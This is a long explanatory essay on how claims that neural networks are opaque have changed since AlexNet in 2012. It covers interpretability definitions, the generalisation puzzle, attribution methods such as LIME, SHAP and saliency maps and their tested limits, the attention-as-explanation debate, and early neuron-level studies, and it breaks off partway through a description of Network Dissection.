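# How claims about neural network opacity have changed since 2012

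## What it means to say a neural network is opaque

AlexNet, an image-recognition program, won a 2012 contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and turned much of artificial intelligence research towards neural networks. Its five best guesses did not include the right label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper). AlexNet arrived at its own settings by working through 1.2 million labelled examples. No one had written a rule for recognising a leopard or a container ship, and the program's makers could not read its settings as rules.

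Since then people have often called such networks opaque, meaning that there is no human-understandable account of why they do what they do, even when anyone can inspect all their numbers. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot see or do not understand. Interpretability is research that tries to explain what a trained network computes and why it gives its outputs.

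The complaint that learning machines are opaque is older than AlexNet. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) puts this remark near the start of the subject. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small network to steer a Humvee by letting it watch him drive. It did well until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved. Pomerleau had to show the network many different images to find out that it had been using the grass at the roadside, which the bridge lacked, to tell which way the road went. Davide Castelvecchi told the story in Nature in October 2016, in an article that Scientific American also ran as *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*.

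### Weights, neurons and layers

A neuron is one unit in a network. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

If a neuron has weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of 0, inputs of 1, 3 and 4 give a total of 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1. With a constant of −2, the total would be −1 and the neuron would output 0. This output is the neuron's activation. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Apart from a few rescaling and pooling steps, AlexNet consists of this operation repeated many times.

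Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. AlexNet has 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters in eight layers. An image enters as 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel of a 224-by-224 square. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning each neuron takes input from only a small patch and the same weights are used for every patch of the image. The first layer applies 96 sets of weights, each covering 11 by 11 pixels, across the image. In the last three layers, every neuron takes input from all the neurons in the layer before. Two of these layers have 4,096 neurons each, so the connections between them alone need about 16.8 million weights. The final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 labels.

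Training sets the weights. It starts from random values, runs some examples through the network, and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the answers are. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. Each weight moves a little in the direction that helps:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

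The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Training AlexNet repeated this loop for five to six days on two graphics cards.

Today's language models are mostly transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer cuts text into short pieces and gives each piece a long list of numbers. Every layer then updates these lists in two stages. In the attention stage, the model computes for each piece how much weight to give to the earlier pieces and mixes information from them into its list, so the list for "it" can include information from a noun ten words back. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) stage handles each piece separately, with neurons much like those in AlexNet's last layers. After the final layer, the model uses the last piece's list to compute a probability for every possible next piece. Models train by predicting the next piece of existing text. Large systems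 now have hundreds of billions of parameters and train on trillions of pieces.

The people who run a neural network can print every weight and record every activation. But interpreting a weight of 0.03 between two neurons requires knowing what each neuron responds to, which depends on thousands of other weights in earlier layers. Working through AlexNet's calculations by hand, at one multiplication a second without breaks, would take nearly two years even if each of its 60 million parameters were used only once, and the convolutional layers use theirs many times. The result would be a label such as "leopard", with no explanation of why the network produced it.

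Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They write that because researchers can measure everything in a network, the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. They use "opacity" to mean hiddenness. In the sense defined above, the complexity they describe is a source of opacity.

### What people say they do not understand

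"We do not understand neural networks" can mean that we do not know why training produces a network that works on examples it has never seen. It can also mean that we do not know what the trained network computes and which of its parts are involved, or why it gave a particular answer to a particular input.

Pomerleau's Humvee shows that a researcher can make progress on one of these questions and none on the others. He discovered why the vehicle swerved at the bridge by testing inputs, without decoding the weights. He still had no full description of how the network turned pixels into steering, and finding that it relied on grass didn't explain why a few minutes of training had been enough for it to drive at all. Readers therefore learn little from a sentence such as "scientists have begun to open the black box" unless they know which question the scientists worked on.

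Secrecy is different from the difficulty of understanding a network. A company may withhold its model's weights, which prevents even skilled outsiders from inspecting them. In a 2016 article on opacity in machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity: deliberate concealment by companies and states, most people's inability to read code, and the mismatch between mathematics in very many dimensions and the scale of human reasoning. Publishing a model ends the concealment but doesn't remove the mismatch. For example, AlexNet's creators released their training code, so a rival with the photographs, two graphics cards and a week could have trained a near copy, but would have understood it no better than they did.

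The opposite term, "interpretable", also caused trouble. In April 2015 Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, questioned the common view that neural networks are black boxes while simple statistical models are interpretable. His KDnuggets article, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, focused on the linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If a diabetes predictor has only a few inputs, one can see from the weights that sugar intake raised the predicted risk and exercise lowered it. Lipton asked what happens when the evidence is spread over a million inputs, as in genomics. A summary of the three largest contributions may then describe very little of what the model did. The weights can also mislead. Adding blood glucose to the diabetes model may shrink the weight on sugar intake or even make it negative, because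 glucose carries the same information in a better form.

Lipton presented a fuller version at a 2016 workshop. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* argues that "interpretable" had no agreed meaning in the research literature and that the word covered several ideas. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution. Post hoc explanations are a separate category. They give useful information about a model's answers without showing how the model works. One example is a set of scores marking which pixels mattered most for a label.

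Linear models clearly have more algorithmic transparency than neural networks, but they are not always more simulatable or decomposable. A linear model with a million inputs is less simulatable than a compact neural network. A linear model that runs on heavily processed inputs loses decomposability because nobody can say what the inputs mean, whereas deep networks usually take in raw pixels or words, which people understand.

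Lipton shows that some linear models are also hard to understand, but this weakens the claim that deep networks are opaque less than a quick reading suggests, because it doesn't make AlexNet easy to understand. Linear models of any size also keep one advantage, which is that each input always contributes its weight times its value, whereas in a deep network the effect of a pixel depends on all the other pixels. Lipton grants this point when he warns that explanations of single answers from a deep network hold only locally. His demand that people define interpretability before saying whether a model has it still stands without qualification.

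### Why training works at all

A network with millions of parameters could store its training examples and fail on new ones. Classical statistics gives two reasons why a model might avoid this: either the family of models is too limited to store arbitrary data, or the training procedure includes regularisation, a penalty or restriction that favours simple solutions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this account in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that the labels no longer depended on what the images showed. They then trained ordinary image networks on this data without changing any settings.

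The networks fitted the random labels. One of them, Inception, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training images and 9.78% on the test images, where random guessing gives 10%. With the true labels and no regularisation, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but scored 85.75% on the test images. Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. The networks could even fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger version of Inception matched 95.20% of the random labels.

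This is awkward for the classical account because of how that account measures the richness of a family of models. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, assigns +1 or −1 to each of n examples by coin flip and asks how well the best model h in the family H can match the flips:

R(H) = E [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the coin flip for example i, and E is the average over all flips. If R is small, theory guarantees that performance on new data will be close to performance in training, but if the family can match any pattern of flips, R is about 1 and the guarantee is useless. Zhang and colleagues had in effect run this test, and the networks matched nearly all the random labels. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR10, that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth as many as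 Inception had.

Adding regularisation does not repair the old explanation, because Inception did most of its generalising without it. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with neither of the two forms tested and 89.05% with both. In one exception, AlexNet with a penalty on large weights failed to fit the random labels. The same architecture, size and training method gave 86% test accuracy on real labels and chance accuracy on random ones, so those three things alone cannot explain generalisation. An explanation must also account for the data and for which of the many possible solutions training picks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents the result under the heading "the generalization puzzle".

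In December 2017, Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the paper, and Ali Rahimi of Google received an award for an older paper at NIPS, the field's main conference. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy, meaning that practitioners relied on tricks that worked but that nobody could explain. Synced (2017) reported that the word provoked Yann LeCun of Facebook to fight back. In a follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht described a growing gap between the field's practical successes and its understanding of its own techniques. They wrote that they had used "alchemy" to mean a method that produces practical results and had not intended it as an insult.

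In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's message insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering usually comes before theory, as the telescope preceded optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He thought the demand for theory had already done harm once, when researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years because no one could prove that training would converge, though it did in practice. He compared using only methods backed by theorems to looking for lost car keys under the street light. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) was more accepting of Rahimi's word, "alchemy", and compared the state of the field to that of cryptography before it had its own theory.

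LeCun himself wrote that theoretical tools had not caught up with practice, but he disagreed that this was grounds for reproach. His examples also imply that a theory will come, though possibly after a long wait. Some fifty years passed between James Watt's engine and Sadi Carnot's theory of it.

Nine years after the talk, the wait continues, but there are more results to show. Simon and colleagues, whose title declares their optimism, report some with predictive power. One concerns the learning rate η. If the loss is pictured as a valley with curvature λ, a training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηλ). When λ is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training should diverge. In experiments that use the whole training set at every step, however, the curvature rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. Theorists can now explain this quantitatively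 by showing how overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions of the loss. Another line of work lets engineers tune a small network and transfer the settings to a large one, which saves them a good deal of money.

The puzzle of the random labels has a partial answer. Networks simple enough to solve exactly learn the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. If large networks behave similarly, they would learn the real structure in labelled photographs before memorising accidental details. Simon and colleagues accept that training favours simple functions, and say the challenge now is to specify how the architecture, the training procedure and the data produce this preference in real networks.

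A language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power grow. The pattern is regular enough for developers to plan around, but no existing theory can reliably predict how steep the curve will be. Simon and colleagues call current understanding "primitive" and write that the training of large models "remains more alchemy than science". The word "alchemy" was a provocation in 2017, but by April 2026 optimists were using it as a plain description.

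Even a finished theory of this kind would cover averages such as loss and curvature. It could explain why training finds good solutions without explaining what a particular trained network does with a photograph or a sentence. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanics would be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own, and they leave those questions to interpretability research.

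### What makes a claim about opacity testable

Many claims about opacity cannot be proved wrong. In a June 2026 blog post, Wladawsky-Berger quotes a New York Times Magazine article warning that people "might never have a complete accounting" of how a model picks its words or its diagnoses. That may be true, but "might never" sets no date, and "complete" sets a standard that hardly anything in science meets. Optimists also make such claims. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, for example, is a prediction with no deadline.

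To be testable, a claim about opacity must specify the network or type of network, the question about it, what would count as answering that question, and the date the claim applies to. The question matters because a theory of how networks train is not evidence about individual answers. The claim that in April 2026 no theory could reliably predict the steepness of the loss curve from the data and the architecture comes close to specifying all of these, and one theory that could do so would disprove it.

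Most of the trouble comes from setting the threshold, which has to be higher than what a person could achieve with no understanding of the network. Suppose someone predicts that by the end of 2028 a researcher will be able to say, from the weights of a given image network and without running it, which of 1,000 new photographs it will label correctly, and will get 900 right. If the network labels 95% of photographs correctly, anyone could get about 950 right by answering "correctly" every time.

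Claims in this form can also be used to judge the people who make them. Calibration is the match between how confident people are in their claims and how often those claims prove true. Someone who makes fifty claims with 80% confidence is well calibrated if about forty come true, and overconfident if only twenty-five do. A single wrong claim is weak evidence of poor calibration, since a well-calibrated person is wrong about one in five claims made at that confidence. The measure applies both to people who say that nobody will ever understand these systems and to people who say that the work is nearly done, provided they specified what they meant and gave a date.

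## Whether anyone can say why a network gave a particular answer

In April 2017, MIT Technology Review published Will Knight's *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* with the subheading "No one really knows how the most advanced algorithms do what they do." Knight (2017) argued that deep learning should not take over medical diagnosis or financial trading until its makers understood it better. One of his examples was Deep Patient, a program that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had trained on the records of about 700,000 people. It predicted disease very well. A doctor who received one of its predictions would want to know which parts of the patient's record had led to it. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* likewise said of neural networks that "Nobody knows quite how they work" and concluded that no one could predict when they might fail.

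The claim that no one can say why a network gave a particular answer was already open to dispute when Knight's article appeared. By then, researchers had spent several years building tools that produce attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to an output.

### How the scoring methods work

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear model. If a network's score for "dog" were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image I₀ it behaves roughly as if it were:

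S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the slope of S with respect to each pixel, measured at I₀

Backpropagation finds these slopes just as it finds the slopes of the loss in training. A colour pixel has three values, so it has three slopes. The method keeps the largest of the three, ignoring sign, and shows it as the pixel's brightness. The resulting picture, called a saliency map, takes a single backward pass to compute.

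These maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and his colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest, and failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winner failed on 29.9%, but its training data included the locations of objects, while their network was trained only on labels.

But a slope describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a model outputs its input x up to a maximum of 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. Integrated gradients, a later method, avoids this problem by moving in small steps from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. It averages the slopes along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in the input. In this example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5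 = 1.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no access to a network's insides. To explain a label for a photograph, it divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs every copy through the network. It then looks for one weight per patch, w, so as to minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w·z′)², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

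Here z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches it kept, and f(z) is the network's score for it. D measures how far the copy is from the original photograph x. Closer copies count for more, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. Only a handful of patches may have nonzero weights. When Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME picked out the fretboard.

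Ribeiro and his co-authors also deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it labelled a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's highlighted patches, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without the patches, so the extra look may account for part of the change.

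LIME's inventors pointed out two of its limits. No set of image patches can explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro", and a linear summary will be wrong if the network is far from linear even near the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting procedure has several sources of uncertainty, which the list of weights does not show.

SHAP followed a month after Knight's article. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a sum of one score per input. They proposed to calculate the scores with a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, that divides a team's winnings among its players. Add the inputs one at a time, note how much the output changes as each arrives, and average over every possible order:

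φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs already present, and the sum runs over every S that leaves out input i. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output; a missing input scores zero; and if a model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's score does not fall.

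The calculation takes a lot of computation, since 20 inputs have over a million subsets. It also requires outputs for incomplete inputs, which most models can't give. Software often fills the gaps with values from other examples, as if the inputs were independent, which can produce unrealistic cases, such as a pregnant 80-year-old in a medical model.

### Two models with the same scores

An AND model and an OR model each take two inputs, which can be 0 or 1. The AND model outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, while the OR model outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Why did each model output 1 for the input (1,1), relative to a baseline of (0,0)?

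| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Change when the input arrives first | 0 | 1 |
| Change when the input arrives second | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output after removing one input | 0 | 1 |

When both inputs are present, the AND model and the OR model have identical Shapley values, 0.5 for each input, but removing one input changes only the AND model's output. Suppose the inputs are a good income and a good credit rating, and the output is a loan. A customer who has both, and is told that each scored 0.5, cannot tell whether she would still get the loan without a good credit rating.

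Removing one input at a time and scoring the change would distinguish the two models, giving each input 1 under AND and 0 under OR. But these scores don't add up to the output, and under OR they make both inputs look irrelevant. LIME's weights depend on σ, the width of the neighbourhood. If all four combinations count equally, LIME also gives every input 0.5 in both models, while a very narrow neighbourhood pushes the weights towards 1 for AND and 0 for OR. These results differ because "How much did this input contribute?" has several reasonable meanings, and a single number per input can capture only one of them.

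### Maps that ignore the network

Saliency maps tend to look convincing because the bright pixels fall on the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced a trained Inception network's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back. By the end, nothing the network had learned remained, so a map that explained its answers should have changed completely.

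Maps made from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, produced nearly the same map throughout. Maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also hardly changed.

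In another experiment, Adebayo's team trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, a method Zhang and his colleagues had used to study generalisation. Once the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, the team compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence, although the network had learned no connection between the shape and the label.

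With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost at once. The method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so the photograph remains visible even when the slopes are random. The team also ran an ordinary edge detector, a program that marks sharp boundaries without using a network, and its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

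*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods tested in this work as having fully passed. But the failures depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, for example a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from the ones it produced for a random network. When a photograph contains one prominent object, a method may highlight that object whatever the weights are, because there is little else to highlight.

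Researchers still use the randomisation test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model, whose maps changed a good deal when its weights were randomised. Passing the test is weak evidence, though, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead people about what the network would do with a different image.

### What scores cannot reveal about changes

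People often want an attribution in order to predict what a change would do. A rejected applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods cannot be relied on for this. The family includes SHAP and integrated gradients, and two properties define it:

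- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over a baseline, such as the training data.
- Linearity: if a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

The difficulty is easiest to see with one input, where completeness alone determines the score. Suppose a loan model uses only income. It gives an applicant on £40,000 a 60% chance and the average applicant 50%, so her income scores +0.1. The score would be the same whether her chance rose or fell with income around £40,000. It compares her with the average applicant, so it doesn't tell her what a pay rise would do, which is what she wanted to know.

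The theorem extends this to any number of inputs under two assumptions. The input must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood in question. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way near x and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this. Now let a user try to decide from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls with an input. Call the test's worst-case rate of correctly recognising a rising model its specificity, and its worst-case rate of correctly recognising a falling one its sensitivity. Then

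specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The proof shows that, for any behaviour near x and any score, some change to the model far from x makes the method return that score.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible functions, which may not describe the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were near chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to chance. The image result matters less, because each input was a single pixel and few people need to know the effect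 of changing one slightly.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs one by one can fail even for very simple functions when the inputs are correlated, and recommends scoring groups of inputs together.

As a remedy, Bilodeau's team proposed running the model many times. They calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a ten-pixel watermark affects an output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the output cannot change faster than a known rate. Pomerleau had used much the same method to find that his steering network relied on grass.

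### The dispute about attention

Language models seemed to come with a built-in explanation of their answers. The recurrent networks of the late 2010s processed a text in both directions and produced a list of numbers, hₜ, for each word. An attention stage then gave each word a weight αₜ, and the network based its answer on the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ. Researchers would highlight the heavily weighted words in a film review and present them as the reason for the network's answer.

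Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explained a network's answer, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing it should change the answer. They compared attention with one such measure, gradients, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. It was usually above 0.6 for simpler networks that processed each word separately.

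Jain and Wallace then altered the attention weights directly. In one review, the network had put most of its attention on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time", and was 99% sure that the review was negative. They found weights that put the attention on "was" instead and left the output unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by 0.006. They attribute this to the network's representation of each word already containing information about the surrounding words, so attention on "was" need not mean that the network used that word. There were exceptions, such as identifying diabetes from hospital notes, where a few telltale words mattered a great deal and moving attention away from them did change the answer.

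The reply came within six months. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights one text at a time, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average review has 179 words and the output is one number, so plenty of weightings will give the same result. A fair opponent would be a complete network, and Wiegreffe and Pinter trained some, with a loss that rewarded the same outputs and different attention:

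loss = difference in outputs − λ × difference in attention

On film reviews, a network trained to differ from the original in its attention weights matched the original's accuracy with substantially different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested both sets of weights in a simple network that saw each word in isolation and had to weight the words as instructed. On F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, this simple network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the network trained to differ. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered. On two news tasks, however, replacing attention with equal weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so attention could hardly have been the reason for the answers there.

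The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing, and they warned researchers against treating attention as the only true explanation of an answer. They also distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which describe the process that produced the output. Neither paper shows that attention gives faithful explanations, though it often gives plausible ones.

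*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone would use attention to explain a network's answer when saliency methods were designed for that purpose, though those methods had the problems described above. Transformers have made attention harder to interpret because they apply it in every layer. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, judged the debate unlikely to end soon.

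### Tests on recent language models

Most evaluations of attribution scores for today's language models work by deleting words. If the scores are right, removing the top-ranked words should damage the answer (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should preserve it (sufficiency). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such measures of faithfulness are not equivalent. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in output, a test that SHAP and integrated gradients pass by construction.

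Results also vary by task. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using a combined deletion and recovery score where higher is better. Multiplying each input by its gradient scored 29.15 on reading comprehension, 8.69 on factual recall and 1.69 on film reviews. Only the paper's own method remained faithful across different kinds of task.

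When a model reasons at length before answering, a word in the question may influence the answer only through a sentence that the model wrote in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the generated text. In deletion tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this method did better than scoring only the direct links in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. That is solid evidence of an improvement, but a relative gain doesn't measure how much of the model's reasoning the scores still miss.

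The tests used to judge explanations have faults too. Some newer ones blur words in proportion to their scores instead of deleting them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that these tests can compare methods unfairly, because a method that gives higher scores on average leaves more of the text intact. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises a more basic problem. Text with words removed is unlike anything most models trained on, so their reaction to it may have little to do with the missing words. The paper's remedy is to train models on masked text from the start.

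*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) deleted the source sentences that seemed to support a model's biographical statements. The deletions had a limited effect for every method tested, because models can write plausible text from what they memorised in training. As with the OR model in the earlier example, if the source and the memory would each be enough to produce a statement, removing the source has no effect even when the model used it.

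In October 2026, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* applied SHAP to 116 of a language model's internal features and compared the scores with the effect of artificially changing each feature's strength. The scores' correlation with the size of the effect was between 0.26 and 0.28, and their correlation with its direction was indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. Bilodeau's team had predicted this failure, in which a positive score does not mean that increasing the input will raise the output.

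### Where attribution still helps

Attribution works better for deciding where in a text to look. In needle-in-a-haystack tests, researchers hide a relevant sentence in a long text, so they know in advance what an attribution method should find. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored each word by how masking the context changed the probability of the model's response, and found the hidden material 6 to 24 percentage points more often than the rival method FlashTrace. A lawyer checking a model's answer about a 300-page contract could use such a tool to choose which clauses to reread. Asking the model what it relied on is quicker, but *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in its replies: omitting material that influenced the answer and citing material that did not.

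Gradients also reliably measure the one thing they were built to measure, the effect of a very small change. Any of these methods can also suggest a fault for people to check. Ribeiro's team had a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and appeared almost only in the atheism examples. On web pages from elsewhere, its accuracy was 57.3%. The team then asked crowd workers with no training in machine learning to read LIME's word lists and strike out words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work per classifier, the retrained versions did better on the new pages, which showed that the workers had largely removed the right words.

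## Whether single neurons in image networks mean anything

An attribution score explains a network's answer to one input. Other researchers studied what each part of a network responds to across many inputs. If one neuron detected wheels and another detected windows, a person could read a layer's activations as a list of what is in the photograph. Two early papers gave opposite impressions of whether this would work.

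In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned only to reconstruct its input from its own activations. The team then tested each neuron as a detector by checking whether its activation passed a threshold when an image showed a cat's face. The best neuron for cats was right 74.8% of the time, and another neuron detected human faces with 81.7% accuracy.

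The famous cat neuron classified about three in four test images correctly, but answering "no" every time would have scored 64.8%, because only about a third of the images showed cats. The neuron was still a product of training, since the best neuron in the same network with random weights reached only 66.0%. Le's team chose the best neuron using the test images, which inflates its score a little, but the best of 100,000 simple filters, chosen the same way, stayed below 68%.

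Two years later, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues questioned whether single neurons were special at all in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They compared the images that most activated a single neuron with the images that scored highest on a random mixture of neurons. To score an image on a mixture, they added up all the activations in a layer, using the same random weights for every image. In a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, the top images for a random mixture shared a stroke or a loop, just as the top images for a single neuron did. AlexNet gave similar results. The team concluded that meaning lay in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

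If Szegedy's team was right, Le's cat neuron would be real but uninformative, because a random mixture of neurons might have done as well. But Szegedy's team judged by eye, from a few top images per mixture, and accepted that this did not explain how the mixtures responded to other images. Le's team had measured accuracy over thousands of images but had not tried random mixtures, so neither experiment showed whether the cat neuron was more accurate than a random mixture would have been.

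### How researchers gave neurons a meaning

The simplest method is to run many images through the network, keep those that activate a neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. In a convolutional layer, researchers usually treat the neurons that share one set of weights as a single unit, and many call that unit a neuron. The top images do not show which part of the picture matters. If they all show dogs on grass, the neuron may detect dogs, grass or both.

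In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a deconvnet, which runs a network's steps in reverse. They passed a photograph through the network, chose one neuron's activation, and set all the others in its layer to zero. They then sent that activation back, layer by layer, until it became a pattern of pixels. Pooling layers are hard to reverse because they keep only the largest activation in each small region and discard its position, so Zeiler and Fergus recorded the positions on the way forward and used them on the way back. The pattern shows which structure in that particular photograph excited the neuron.

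The method worked less well on networks without such pooling layers. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that it produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of one such network. The paper proposes guided backpropagation instead, which later failed the randomisation test by Adebayo's team.

Feature visualisation does without a photograph. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image to excite the neuron more:

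new image = old image + η × (slope of the neuron's activation with respect to each pixel)

This method works like training, except that it adjusts the image's pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and Le's team used a version of it to check their face neuron. Chris Olah and colleagues at Google made it a much more polished tool in *Feature Visualization* (2017). In a blog post the same day, Google Research (2017) announced that it could visualise what every neuron in GoogLeNet, a version of the Inception network, detects. The pictures showed edges in the early layers, followed by textures, patterns and then parts of objects.

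Without further restrictions, the procedure tends to produce images that look like noise. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* lists the usual remedies, such as shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before an optimisation step and penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels. These make the images legible, but an image's appearance then depends partly on what its makers thought a good image should look like.

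### What happens when the axes rotate

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced looking with counting. They assembled a set of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of about 1,200 concepts appeared, from colours and textures to lamps and horses. For each unit they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded, and marked the regions of every image where the unit passed it. They then compared these regions with the regions that people had marked for each concept:

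IoU = (pixels in both regions) ÷ (pixels in at least one of them)

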